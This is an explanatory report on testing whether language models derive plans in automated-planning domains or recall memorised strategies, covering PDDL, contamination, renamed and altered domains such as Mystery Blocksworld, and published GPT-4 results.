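# Testing whether language models reason about a planning domain or recall memorised solutions

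## Planning domains and how language models are tested on them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, and finds such a sequence. Since 2022, researchers have given the same problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large collections of text. A correct answer from such a model is hard to interpret because many of the standard planning problems, and methods for solving them, have been public for decades. The model may have derived the plan from the rules in its prompt (the text the user supplies), or it may have recalled it, which in this report means reproducing a solution, or the strategy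 behind one, from its training data.

### States, actions and plans

A planning domain is a family of problems that share the same kinds of objects, facts and actions. The best known is Blocksworld, in which an arm rearranges blocks on a table. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a commonly used set of planning tests for language models, gives the rules of Blocksworld in plain English. The arm can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another block, put a block down on the table, or stack it on another block. It can hold only one block at a time. It can take only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top, and can stack a block only on another clear block.

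One of the PlanBench examples, minus a fourth block that plays no part, has three blocks. Blue sits on orange, while orange and red stand on the table. The goal is to have orange on blue. Four actions are enough:

| Action | What must be true first | Facts that stop being true | Facts that become true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | blue is on orange, blue is clear, arm is empty | blue is on orange, blue is clear, arm is empty | arm holds blue, orange is clear |
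| Put down blue | arm holds blue | arm holds blue | blue is on the table, blue is clear, arm is empty |
| Pick up orange | orange is clear, orange is on the table, arm is empty | orange is clear, orange is on the table, arm is empty | arm holds orange |
| Stack orange on blue | arm holds orange, blue is clear | arm holds orange, blue is clear | orange is on blue, orange is clear, arm is empty |

The red block never moves, and the facts about it carry over from one state to the next. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions behind the table. A state *s* is the set of facts true at a given moment. An action *a* has sets of preconditions pre(*a*), add effects add(*a*) and delete effects del(*a*), all of which are facts. The action is applicable when every precondition is in *s*, and it produces the new state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*) by removing the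 deleted facts and then inserting the added ones. A goal is also a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state the previous one produces, and the final state contains every goal fact. In classical planning, the only kind considered here, actions have no random outcomes and the planner can see the whole state.

Researchers write all this down in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the International Planning Competition (IPC), a recurring contest between planners. The action of picking up a block looks like this:

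```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (and (clear ?ob) (on-table ?ob) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?ob)
               (not (clear ?ob))
               (not (on-table ?ob))
               (not (arm-empty))))
```

Here `?ob` stands for any block. This action and the other three make up the domain, which usually has a file to itself. A second file holds the instance, that is, one particular problem with its own objects, starting state and goal (the literature also calls it a task or a problem):

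```
(:objects red blue orange)
(:init (on blue orange) (on-table orange) (on-table red)
       (clear blue) (clear red) (arm-empty))
(:goal (on orange blue))
```

One domain file serves any number of instances, and a short program can generate new instances at random. The published instances sometimes share features that the domain file does not specify. In Spanner, another competition domain, a worker collects spanners on the way to a gate and tightens nuts there, using each spanner once. The PDDL rules allow any layout of locations, but Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that every instance uses a one-way corridor. A solver that has encountered Spanner before can therefore use information that is not in the rules.

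### Checking plans and counting them

A validator is a program that decides whether a plan works. The usual one is VAL, which the competition also uses. It starts from the initial state, checks the preconditions of the first action, applies its effects, and continues until an action fails or the plan ends. If no action fails, it checks whether the plan has reached the goal. If the plan above began with picking up orange, VAL would reject it at once, because blue is still on top. If the plan stopped after three actions, VAL would reject it for not reaching the goal, even though every step was legal.

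Language models write text, so their answers must be converted into actions before the plan can be evaluated. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had the model put each action on its own line, then matched each line against templates, reading the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects. They excluded instances where no plan could be extracted. PlanBench is stricter and counts such answers as failures.

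VAL accepts any valid plan, not just one that matches a stored answer, unless the experimenter asks for a shortest plan. In one PlanBench example, the shortest plan has four actions. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, took six because it put a block on the table unnecessarily, and Valmeekam and colleagues scored the answer as a success. Planning researchers call the task satisficing planning when any valid plan is acceptable, and optimal planning when the plan must have minimum cost.

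Coverage is the number or share of instances for which a solver produces a valid plan. In PlanBench, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 206 of 600 Blocksworld instances, a coverage of 34.3 per cent. Coverage is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the instances. According to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. The paper's own set includes problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 actions. Limits on time and attempts also matter. In the paper's comparison, each language model had one attempt per instance and no outside tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory.

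A classical planner is a search program that works from the formal description alone. It fills in the action templates with the objects of the instance and explores the states that the actions lead to. This only requires checking whether two symbols are the same. If an experimenter replaces `pick-up` with `attack` and `clear` with `province` throughout both files, the planner still has the same states, connected in the same way, and the plan it finds differs only in its labels. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the original and the renamed domain as identical for a standard planner. For a language model they are two different texts, and its training data may have included a good deal about the original domain.

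### Plans, generalized plans and heuristics

Experimenters ask language models for three kinds of output. The simplest is a plan for one instance, as in the example above. The model has to solve each new instance from scratch, and its answer grows with the length of the plan.

A generalized plan is a program that outputs a plan for any instance of a domain. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a domain and two example instances, then asked it to describe a strategy in words and write a Python function to carry it out. They ran the function on training instances and sent any errors back for correction, up to four times. Such a program contains loops and branches. For Blocksworld, it might put every block on the table and then build each goal stack from the bottom up. In *Improved Generalized Planning with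 LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) read the programs that had solved all their test instances and found that most were built around one loop over the goal facts. Larger instances take more passes through the loop, so a correct program has no built-in limit on instance size.

The remaining option is a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A search program calls it on each new state and explores the most promising states first. The model's mistakes can do less damage here because the search applies only legal actions, though a poor estimate may slow the search or make it run out of time.

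Corrêa and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 for 25 heuristics per domain and kept the one that solved the most training instances. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Its Blocksworld heuristic assigns a value to each block that the goal mentions. If the block is resting in the wrong place, the heuristic counts the blocks above it, adds one and doubles the result. If the arm is holding the block, the value is one. On the three-block instance, this gives 4 at the start and then 2, 2, 1 and 0 as the plan proceeds, while the true distances are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In other states the heuristic overestimates, which is harmless when any valid plan is acceptable.

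Optimal planning is more demanding. The standard search method, A\*, guarantees an optimal plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the distance to the goal. Pereira and colleagues give an example from Miconic, a domain in which a lift carries passengers to their floors. The heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger, who must board and leave, and one for each passenger in the lift, who must leave. It adds one for each floor, other than the current one, where someone is waiting or wants to get out, because the lift must visit it. The total is admissible because no plan can use fewer actions.

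A model can write a program that solves a planning domain by recalling a known strategy, without reasoning about the domain. Silver and colleagues took roughly the view that a program is safer evidence of reasoning than a plan, since writing one requires understanding the domain as a whole. They thought GPT-4's training data was likely to include the definitions of their four standard domains, but unlikely to include generalized plans for them. However, a model that has seen a strategy described in words doesn't need to have seen the finished Python code. The Blocksworld strategy just described appears in a 1992 complexity analysis by Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau, which showed that it never needs more than twice the minimum number of moves. It fits into a sentence, and any model that can program can turn that sentence into a function. Recalling a strategy also helps more than recalling a plan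 for a single instance, because the strategy solves every instance of the domain, including new ones generated for the test.

A model can also recall a general method rather than a specific solution. Silver and colleagues had to tell GPT-4 to avoid search because it otherwise tended to write a general search program. They attributed this to the association between PDDL and search in its training data. Such a program can solve small instances of almost any domain without containing any knowledge specific to that domain.

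Corrêa and colleagues note that R1's heuristics for Blocksworld and Spanner did not implement the efficient strategies known for those domains. This is some evidence against the simplest form of copying, though it does not exclude other sources. The Spanner heuristic also shows that a program written by a model may depend on the names of objects, which a planner ignores. It looks for a worker called `bob`, the name in the example instances, and treats the state as unsolvable if it finds none.

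### Why researchers suspect recall

The standard domains are old and thoroughly documented. Blocksworld was a textbook example long before PDDL existed. Logistics, in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities, dates from the 1998 competition. The competition's domain files, instances and instance generators are public, and open-source planners can solve many of the instances in seconds. Papers and lecture notes explain the solution strategies in prose.

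This problem is generally called contamination, which means that test problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, includes close variants of the test problems in its definition. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds that memorised partial answers and closely related information can also undermine a test when the way a model reaches its answer matters as much as the answer. Planning is such a case. Newly generated Blocksworld instances may be free of contamination in the narrow sense, because they did not exist when the model was trained, but the model may still recall how to solve Blocksworld problems.

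Outsiders can seldom check directly whether a model's training data included a test problem, because developers often keep that data closed, as *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) observes. A growing body of research finds that models do better on problems released before their training cutoff. Some of the statistical detectors that are best at spotting verbatim copies lose accuracy on paraphrases. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that a finding of "no contamination detected" reflects the method and the access its users had, and does not show that the training data were clean.

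### Approximate retrieval or reasoning

The best-known sceptic is Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University whose group built PlanBench. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns its stored data exactly, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word from pieces of what it has read, so it can produce text that is new as a whole without reasoning. Kambhampati illustrates the difficulty of telling retrieval from reasoning with the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates' answers may have shown how well they could analyse a problem, but a correct answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied interview questions.

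He considers pattern-finding useful in its own right, but argues that a shortcut amounts to reasoning only if the solver can establish from first principles that it is correct. He also distinguishes knowledge about a domain, which models have in abundance, from the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan whose steps do not undo one another. His evidence was mainly that GPT-4's modest success in Blocksworld largely vanished when his group disguised the names. He was writing before the first reasoning models appeared, so this evidence concerns an earlier kind of system, but his argument about how to interpret a correct answer does not depend on the model's age.

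Corrêa and colleagues take the opposite view. Planning problems have exact rules, and a validator can check every answer. Their difficulty ranges from trivial to extreme, and the domains differ widely. Strong performance under these conditions, they write, "signals genuine reasoning ability rather than simply task memorization". They generated 45 new instances for each of eight competition domains. Because these instances did not exist when the models were trained, the models could not have memorised plans of several hundred steps for them. The best recent models solved about as many instances as leading classical planners.

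Solving new instances of an old domain is convincing evidence against recalled plans, but weaker evidence against recalled strategies. When Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning that Google's Gemini models write out before answering, they found that in Blocksworld the model often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and rebuilding. Following that method through a large instance is still an achievement, since the model has to keep track of where each block is and a single illegal step makes the whole plan invalid. But a new instance of an old domain cannot show whether the model could have found the method itself. Three of the same researchers were among those who later tested heuristics in *LeanPlan*. That team added three domains of its own to the ten from the competition, reasoning that a model cannot have met an unpublished domain in public training data.

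## What each kind of changed domain can show in principle

To test whether a model can solve problems without a strategy it has read about, experimenters have to change more than the instance. They can change the names, the rules or the whole domain, and each change removes a different part of what the model might recall. Each change may also make the problem harder, which makes failures harder to interpret.

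### Degrees of change

Changing only the instance sometimes changes less than it seems. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, which gives 169 combinations of a starting state and a complete goal. Many of these differ only in which block has which colour, and if such combinations count as one, 29 remain. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) urge language-model researchers to adopt the evaluation standards of automated planning in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They warn that instance generators do not rule out such duplicates, so a random split can put the same problem in both the training and test sets. Splitting by number of blocks does not always help either, because if no plan is longer than ten actions, the solver moves at most five blocks, however many are on the table.

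A renamed domain has the same rules as a known one but different names. It is anonymised if the new names are meaningless, like random strings or `action_1`, and costumed if they describe a different but sensible situation. Some experiments instead use ordinary words that do not fit together, such as `attack` for `pick-up`. An altered domain differs from a known one in at least one rule, so old solutions may fail. It usually keeps the original names.

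Held-out and invented domains can in principle give the strongest evidence that a model is reasoning rather than recalling solutions. A held-out domain is one that the experimenters have left out of a training set they control, though it may be old and famous. If they are further training an existing model, it may have seen the domain in its earlier training. An invented domain is one that somebody wrote for the test and had not published before. Katz and colleagues recall that the organisers of the planning competition likewise had to introduce new domains every time, because they wanted to test planners on unknown problems. An invented domain loses its advantage once it is public, because later models can train on it.

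### Renaming as a one-to-one map

Suppose we give a new name to every action, object and predicate (a word such as `clear` or `on` that states a fact) in a planning domain and one of its instances, with no two sharing a name. A plan solves the original instance exactly when the same plan, written with the new names, solves the renamed instance.

The proof follows the plan one action at a time. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and because *f* is one-to-one, this holds exactly when *f*(pre(*a*)) ⊆ *f*(*s*). The resulting states also correspond:

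*f*((*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)) = (*f*(*s*) \ *f*(del(*a*))) ∪ *f*(add(*a*))

Each renamed action can be applied at the same step as the original and leads to the renamed version of the same state. At the end of the plan, the renamed goal facts are true exactly when the original ones are. This only works if the renaming is one-to-one. If `clear` and `on-table` both became `province`, an action that deleted one fact would also delete the other.

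Lequen, Cooper and Maris (2024), in *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models*, define a broader relation called isomorphism. It matches the facts and actions of one instance with those of another so that preconditions, effects, starting state and goal all correspond. The paper gives the example of a Rubik's cube whose colours have been consistently replaced, yellow with purple, blue with light green, and so on. Every solution to the original cube also solves the recoloured one. Every renaming produces an isomorphic instance, but two instances can also be isomorphic when substituting words cannot turn one description into the other, so a problem can be disguised more thoroughly than by renaming alone.

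Under this definition, a renaming *f* pairs each plan for *I* with exactly one plan of the same length for *f*(*I*), so the two instances have equally many plans of every length. If a rule change alters the number of plans of any length, no renaming maps the old instance to the new one.

In the three-block problem from the previous section, blue sits on orange, red stands beside them, and the goal is to have orange on blue. The problem has exactly two four-action plans. One unstacks blue, puts it on the table, picks up orange and stacks orange on blue. The other differs only in stacking blue on red instead of putting it on the table. If an experimenter deletes `clear` from the add effects of put-down, a block that the arm has put on the table can never be lifted or built on again. The first plan then fails at its last step because blue is not clear. Only one four-action plan is left, so no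 one-to-one map can pair the original problem's four-action plans with those of the changed problem.

Old plans can fail in a new domain even if it is only a renaming of the old one. For example, if the experimenter exchanged the definitions of `stack` and `unstack`, most old plans would fail, but the two domains would still be the same under a renaming *f* that swaps the two names.

### Three explanations of a correct plan

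A valid plan may come from recall of wording, recall of strategy, or derivation. In recall of wording, the model continues the text using what it has learned about which action names tend to follow which descriptions. In recall of strategy, it recognises the problem under its present names, retrieves a method, and applies it using those names. In derivation, it works out from the stated rules what each action permits and leads to, and would have found a plan even without having read about the domain.

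Experiments have found signs of both kinds of recall. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), researchers tested a model they had trained on planning problems on a version of Blocksworld with unfamiliar names. They report that the model tended to ignore the new description and produce actions from the original Blocksworld, which is the error we would expect if it were recalling wording.

Recall of strategy looks different. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B the same Blocksworld puzzles under 15 sets of names. Under one set, made up of random strings, the model stated in its reasoning that the task was Blocksworld and translated the strings into the familiar actions. It used about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), compared with 15,000 to 20,000 under other names.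 The researchers suspect that the model's training data included some version of the renamed domain.

They saw no such recognition under the other names and believe the model was working out its solutions there. That is plausible, though a model can use a familiar method without mentioning its source. They also found that the network's internal vectors for the names of corresponding actions became more alike across the sets of names as the reasoning went on. The model was evidently picking up each name's role from the context. It would need to do this whether it was recalling a strategy or deriving a solution, so the finding is mainly evidence against recall of wording.

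| Change | Recall of wording predicts | Recall of strategy predicts | Derivation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance, known domain | Success where the instance resembles published ones | Success | Success |
| Renamed domain | Failure, often with the old action names | Success if the model recognises the domain | Success |
| Altered domain, where the change breaks the known strategy | Failure, with plans that fit the old rules | Failure, unless the model repairs the strategy | Success |
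| Held-out or invented domain | Failure | Failure, unless a known domain is close enough to lend its strategy | Success |

"Success" in the table means success within the model's limits, because a model that derives its plans can still make mistakes in long ones.

An altered domain tests derivation only if the change makes the usual strategy fail. Under the changed put-down rule, putting every block on the table and rebuilding no longer works, because every block the arm puts down is stuck there. If a different change left that strategy intact, success would be weak evidence that the model derived its plan. Invented domains have a similar weakness, because a new domain about ferries and crates may have the same structure as Logistics, with boats as the vehicles.

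The choice of domain also matters, because not every domain has a short strategy to recall. Katz and colleagues note that finding any plan in Blocksworld is easy with the method just mentioned, but finding a shortest plan is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known that works for every instance. They caution against drawing conclusions about planning in general from domains that a fixed policy can solve without search. An experimenter could therefore make a recalled strategy less useful by asking for shortest plans, without changing the domain.

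### A worked example with invented likelihoods

A small calculation, with figures invented for illustration, makes the difference between renaming and altering rules more precise. Each of the three explanations starts with a probability of one third. A hypothetical model solves most instances of a renamed domain, and later most instances of an altered domain whose new rule breaks the known strategy. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each explanation by the chance of the result under that explanation, then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. The calculation treats the two results as independent once the explanation is fixed.

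| Illustrative figures | Recall of wording | Recall of strategy | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any test | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of success on the renamed domain | 5% | 80% | 90% |
| Probability after that success | 3% | 46% | 51% |
| Chance of success on the altered domain | 2% | 15% | 75% |
| Probability after both successes | 0.1% | 15% | 85% |

Success on the renamed domain multiplies the odds of derivation against recall of wording by 18, but multiplies the odds of derivation against recall of strategy by only 1.125. It would take twenty independent successes to raise the latter odds to ten to one, and further renamings of the same domain are not independent, since a model that recognises Blocksworld under one set of names may well recognise it under the next. Success on the altered domain multiplies the odds of derivation against recall of strategy by five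 in a single test. Other figures would change these results, but the pattern will hold as long as recognising a domain and deriving a plan both make success on a renamed domain likely.

### Why failure is harder to interpret

On the same figures, failure on the renamed domain would raise the probability of recall of wording to 76 per cent and reduce that of derivation to 8 per cent. Valmeekam and colleagues drew roughly this inference when GPT-4 did far worse on Blocksworld with disguised names. They wrote that reasoning "should have been robust to such kinds of obfuscation" and concluded that the earlier success was more likely due to pattern matching.

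The inference depends on how well a model that does reason would perform with the new names. Suppose that unfamiliar names make the task harder, lowering the chance of success from 90 to 50 per cent under derivation and from 80 to 40 per cent under recall of strategy. After the same failure, the probability of derivation is now 24 per cent and that of recall of wording is 46 per cent. After a success, the probability of recall of wording would still fall to about 5 per cent. Success on a renamed domain is therefore informative whether or not the new names make reasoning harder, but failure is informative only if there is reason to think that they do not.

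Changing how a problem is described, while keeping its states and moves the same, does not make it harder for a classical planner, but it can make it much harder for people. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, discuss versions of the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In some versions, monsters pass globes to one another, and in others they change the sizes of the globes they hold. The possible states and moves correspond exactly, yet people took about twice as long when the globes changed size as when they changed hands. Across a wider set of versions, the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original with disks and pegs. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the differences to working memory, because some versions require people to hold more in mind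 just to check whether a move is legal, which leaves no room for planning ahead. Once people had mastered the rules, they finished about equally fast in every version. These results do not suggest that the people who struggled were recalling memorised solutions.

Results are more mixed for logic puzzles, where meaningless names don't always hurt performance. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on problems with the same logical form but different content. With nonsense words, both leaned slightly towards calling an argument valid. On the Wason task, which asks which cards to turn over to test a rule, some models did better with nonsense nouns than with meaningful ones.

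Renamed domains also create difficulties specific to language models. A random string usually breaks into more tokens than an ordinary word, so the same problem becomes a longer text. A real word such as `attack` has associations that the model has to ignore. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's accuracy on the same puzzles ranged from 5 to 47 per cent depending on the set of names. It did worst when the names suggested a coherent alternative, such as gardening or legal proceedings. Katz and colleagues conclude that misleading or uninformative names may make such domains unsuitable for reliably evaluating language models. That seems fair when a model fails, but too strong when it succeeds, because success is still hard to explain by recall of wording.

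Altering or inventing a domain can make the planning problem itself harder. In standard Blocksworld, every action is reversible, so a solver can recover from any legal mistake. Under the changed put-down rule, a single wrong move can make the goal unreachable. A model might fail there because it kept using the old strategy or because the new problem requires more foresight.

### Controls

The most direct way to deal with added difficulty is to measure it with a planner. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld instances whose shortest plans they had found by exhaustive search, and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the predicate and action names. The shortest plans stayed the same length, but the success rate of the model they tested, Qwen 2.5-72B, fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent. Longer plans cannot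 explain the drop, but lost recall may not be the cause either, because meaningless names also make the text harder to read. With only 40 instances in one domain, the size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95 per cent intervals for the two success rates are 52 to 80 per cent and 26 to 55 per cent.

Instances from an altered or invented domain are not automatically as hard as those they are compared with, and measuring their difficulty by exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as they grow. Debnath and colleagues show that a standard heuristic called *h*<sub>add</sub> can be used instead. It estimates how many actions are needed to make each fact true, ignoring any facts that actions delete. The estimate is 0 for a fact that is already true. For any other fact, it is 1 plus the estimates for the preconditions of an action that achieves it, using the action with the lowest total. In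 the three-block problem, the estimate is 1 for making orange clear, 2 for holding orange and 3 for having it on blue. The shortest plan takes 4 actions, because the arm must also release blue before it can pick up orange. Despite such errors, the heuristic ranked instances in nearly the right order. Its average rank correlation with the shortest plan length was 0.93 over three domains, where 1 would be a perfect match. The comparison covered only instances small enough for exhaustive search, so it is less certain how well the ranking holds for large ones.

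Experimenters also need to know whether the model has understood the change. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), a study of familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions, introduced a comprehension check. This is a much simpler question whose answer differs between the usual conditions and the new ones. For arithmetic in base nine, it asks for the next whole number, such as the one after 8, which is 10 instead of 9. For the altered Blocksworld, one could ask whether a block is clear after the arm has put it on the table. A model that gets this wrong is still using the old rules, so its failure to plan is weak evidence about whether it could plan under the new ones.

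Tests need to be repeated because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run can mislead. The spread that Kharlapenko and colleagues found shows that a single set of names can mislead too. Katz and colleagues add that researchers should report every model call, retry and tool. If a model can submit plans to a validator until one passes, its success may show only that valid plans are common among its guesses, or that the problem resembles something it has seen.

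More runs and more instances do not make up for a lack of domains. Instances of one domain usually share a strategy, so a model that recalls it will succeed on most of them together. Suppose that a model's true coverage varies between domains with a standard deviation τ, and that an experiment uses *D* domains with *n* instances each. The standard error of average coverage, as an estimate for domains in general, is then

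√(τ²/*D* + σ²/(*Dn*))

where σ² is the variance of a single result, at most 0.25. If τ is 25 percentage points (an illustrative value), 600 instances of one domain give a standard error of about 25 points, and no number of further instances will reduce it. Sixty instances from each of ten domains give about 8 points for the same amount of testing. Anyone who wants to say something about planning, and not just about Blocksworld, has to count domains. Katz and colleagues likewise recommend a large variety of domains, with instances of increasing difficulty.

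They also respond to the objection that contamination is inevitable and that researchers should move on to harder, more realistic tests. They agree that tests should withstand memorisation, but warn that in such tests correctness may become a matter of opinion, and a single score may mix planning with reading, tool use and formatting. They prefer tests that keep a formal definition of success and vary one thing at a time. This is a good argument for renamed and altered domains, despite the doubts about unfamiliar names, because an experimenter can state exactly what has changed.

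### Whether planning is one ability

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that derivation involves at least two abilities, whereas the three explanations treat it as something a model either can or cannot do. The paper uses *ACPBench Hard*, a set of open-ended questions about the parts of planning, with 130 questions of each of eight kinds. Some kinds concern single steps, such as which actions are possible in a given state and which facts an action will change. Others concern everything that could happen from a given state, and ask for a fact that can never become true, an action that can never become possible, or a landmark, which is a fact that every plan must make true at some point.

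Eleven openly available models, with up to 27 billion parameters, answered the questions directly, with written reasoning, or with files in which to keep track of states and dead ends. Huang and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. If planning is one ability, model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability σ(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*j*</sub>), where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). If there are two abilities and a question requires both, the probability is a product:

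σ(θ<sub>*i*1</sub> − *b*<sub>*j*1</sub>) × σ(θ<sub>*i*2</sub> − *b*<sub>*j*2</sub>)

The two chances multiply, so a model with a 0.9 chance on one factor and 0.2 on the other succeeds 18 per cent of the time, and strength in one ability cannot offset weakness in the other. This version did best on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. It correctly predicted 86.1 per cent of answers outside the fitted data, a modest gain over the 84.7 per cent for the version with a single ability.

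Models judged single steps, which the researchers call operational reasoning, more accurately when they were larger and when they wrote out their reasoning. Their ability to judge what is reachable, which the researchers call structural enumeration, barely changed. Qwen3.5-27B was better at using information about what is reachable than at generating it. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 57 to 70 per cent when it received a complete and correct list of what could be reached, but fell to 35 per cent when it had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because the program misrepresented the problem or listed the states incorrectly.

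The labels are the researchers' interpretation of two statistical dimensions, and questions about which actions are possible were hard on both. The study also left out the strongest commercial models. The best recent models solve large planning problems, so the plateau may not extend to them.

If the division holds, it complicates the test with altered rules. A comprehension check like the one above covers only a single step. A model could correctly answer that a block on the table is no longer clear, and still put blue on the table because it fails to work out that this makes the goal unreachable. That would look like a recalled strategy, but the cause would be a failure to look ahead. Asking the model whether orange can still get onto blue once blue is on the table would help distinguish these causes.

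## Mystery Blocksworld, 2022 to 2024

Mystery Blocksworld, the best-known renamed domain in research on language models, is Blocksworld with new names for its actions and facts. Results on it were the main evidence in 2023 that GPT-4's plans did not come from reasoning, and some of the first evidence a year later that reasoning models were different. The idea comes from a 1998 contest between planning programs.

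### The 1998 competition

Drew McDermott, who had led the work on PDDL, also prepared problems for the first planning competition, held in June 1998. *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* (McDermott, 2000) reports that five planners competed. According to *AIPS Competitions*, an account of the first two contests, McDermott collected problems from the competitors and added some of his own, including a domain called Mystery whose objects and actions had "semantically useless names". Mystery and a companion domain, Mprime, were really transport problems like those of Logistics, which appeared in the same contest under its own name.

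Valmeekam and colleagues write that McDermott wanted to check whether the planners were truly domain-independent, meaning that they could work from any formal description without special treatment. Names meant nothing to the planners, but a programmer could have added code that helped whenever the input looked like Logistics. Disguised names made it harder for people to build in such knowledge of a domain. *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, ICAPS's official results page, records that teams had two or three days for last-minute tuning in the first round. The second round used Mprime again and allowed no further tuning.

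Like the programmer, a language model can use what it has learned about trucks and blocks, in its case from its training text.

### Disguising Blocksworld

The group around Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati released the first version of its planning tests in 2022. In February 2023 these still used only ordinary Blocksworld, and Valmeekam and colleagues reported that GPT-3 and BLOOM, an openly available model, produced valid plans only about 3 per cent of the time. GPT-4 then solved about a third of the instances, which raised the question of how it did so. Later in 2023 the group added two disguised versions, one with misleading English words and one with random strings. This is what happened to the action of picking up a block:

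| | Ordinary | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up | attack | `1jpkithdyjmlikck` |
| Facts that must be true first, and then stop being true | block is clear | province | `aqcjuuehivl8auwt` |
| | block is on the table | planet | `51nbwlachmfartjn` |
| | hand is empty | harmony | `3covmuy4yrjthijd` |
| Fact that becomes true | hand holds the block | pain | `gk5asm3f7u1fekpj` |

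In the misleading version, unstacking became "feast", putting down became "succumb" and stacking became "overcome". If one block was on another, the first object "craved" the second. Much of this vocabulary comes from McDermott's Mystery, where it described a transport problem.

The researchers presented each problem either in plain language or in PDDL. In the plain-language prompts, the disguise changed more than the names. The ordinary prompt describes blocks and a hand in everyday sentences, and the reader has to infer that taking one block off another leaves the lower one clear. The disguised prompt lists the facts that each action requires, makes true and makes false. It also describes stacking as overcoming one object "from" another, although "from" suggests taking something away. The PDDL prompts allow a cleaner comparison because the two versions differ only in the names they use.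 These include the name of the domain, which is `blocksworld-4ops` in the ordinary file, so a model can identify the domain from its title alone.

The test set was PlanBench's 600 instances, with three to five blocks. Each prompt was either zero-shot, with no solved example, or one-shot, with one solved instance before the new one. In a further plain-language condition, the solved example also gave the full state before and after each action and explained why the action was allowed. The model answered each prompt once, and VAL checked the plan.

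### What GPT-4 did

Valmeekam and colleagues report these numbers of valid plans out of 600 for GPT-4. A dash means they give no result for that combination.

| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language, zero-shot | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain language, one-shot | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| Plain language, one-shot with states and reasons | 214 | 54 | – |
| PDDL, zero-shot | 106 | 3 | – |
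| PDDL, one-shot | 75 | 17 | – |

With zero-shot prompts in plain language, GPT-4 produced 210 valid plans on the original problems, one when they were disguised with misleading words, and none when they were disguised with random strings. The disguised prompt's different style cannot be the main cause of this drop, because GPT-4's zero-shot score also fell from 106 to 3 in PDDL, where only the names changed.

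Older models started with lower scores, so they had less room to fall. In the one-shot plain-language setting, GPT-3.5 fell from 37 to 0 on both disguised versions, and InstructGPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 41 to 14 with misleading words and 5 with random strings.

Including a solved example in the prompt raised GPT-4's scores on the disguised instances but lowered its score on ordinary PDDL instances. One possible reason is that GPT-4 copied the example's plan and changed the objects, which works only when the same sequence of actions solves the new problem. An instance in the paper's appendix suggests that it sometimes did this. Block *a* stands on *b*, block *d* stands on *c*, and the goal is to have *c* on *a*. The example plan was to unstack a block, put it down, pick up another and stack it. In ordinary PDDL, GPT-4 unstacked *a* from *b*, put it down, and tried to pick up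 *c*, which was impossible because *d* was on top of it. With misleading names, it gave the same plan in the new words and failed at the same step. GPT-4 solved this instance only when it was written in ordinary plain language.

GPT-4 made a more basic mistake on the same instance when it had to write out states and reasons using the misleading words. It began by attacking *d*, which means picking *d* up from the table, and justified this by stating that "planet" was true of *d*. But the state it had written just above listed "planet" only for *b* and *c*. Comparing the rule with that short list would have been enough to avoid the error, and this requires no planning. One instance cannot show how common such mistakes were, but it shows that a failure on Mystery Blocksworld may occur before any planning begins.

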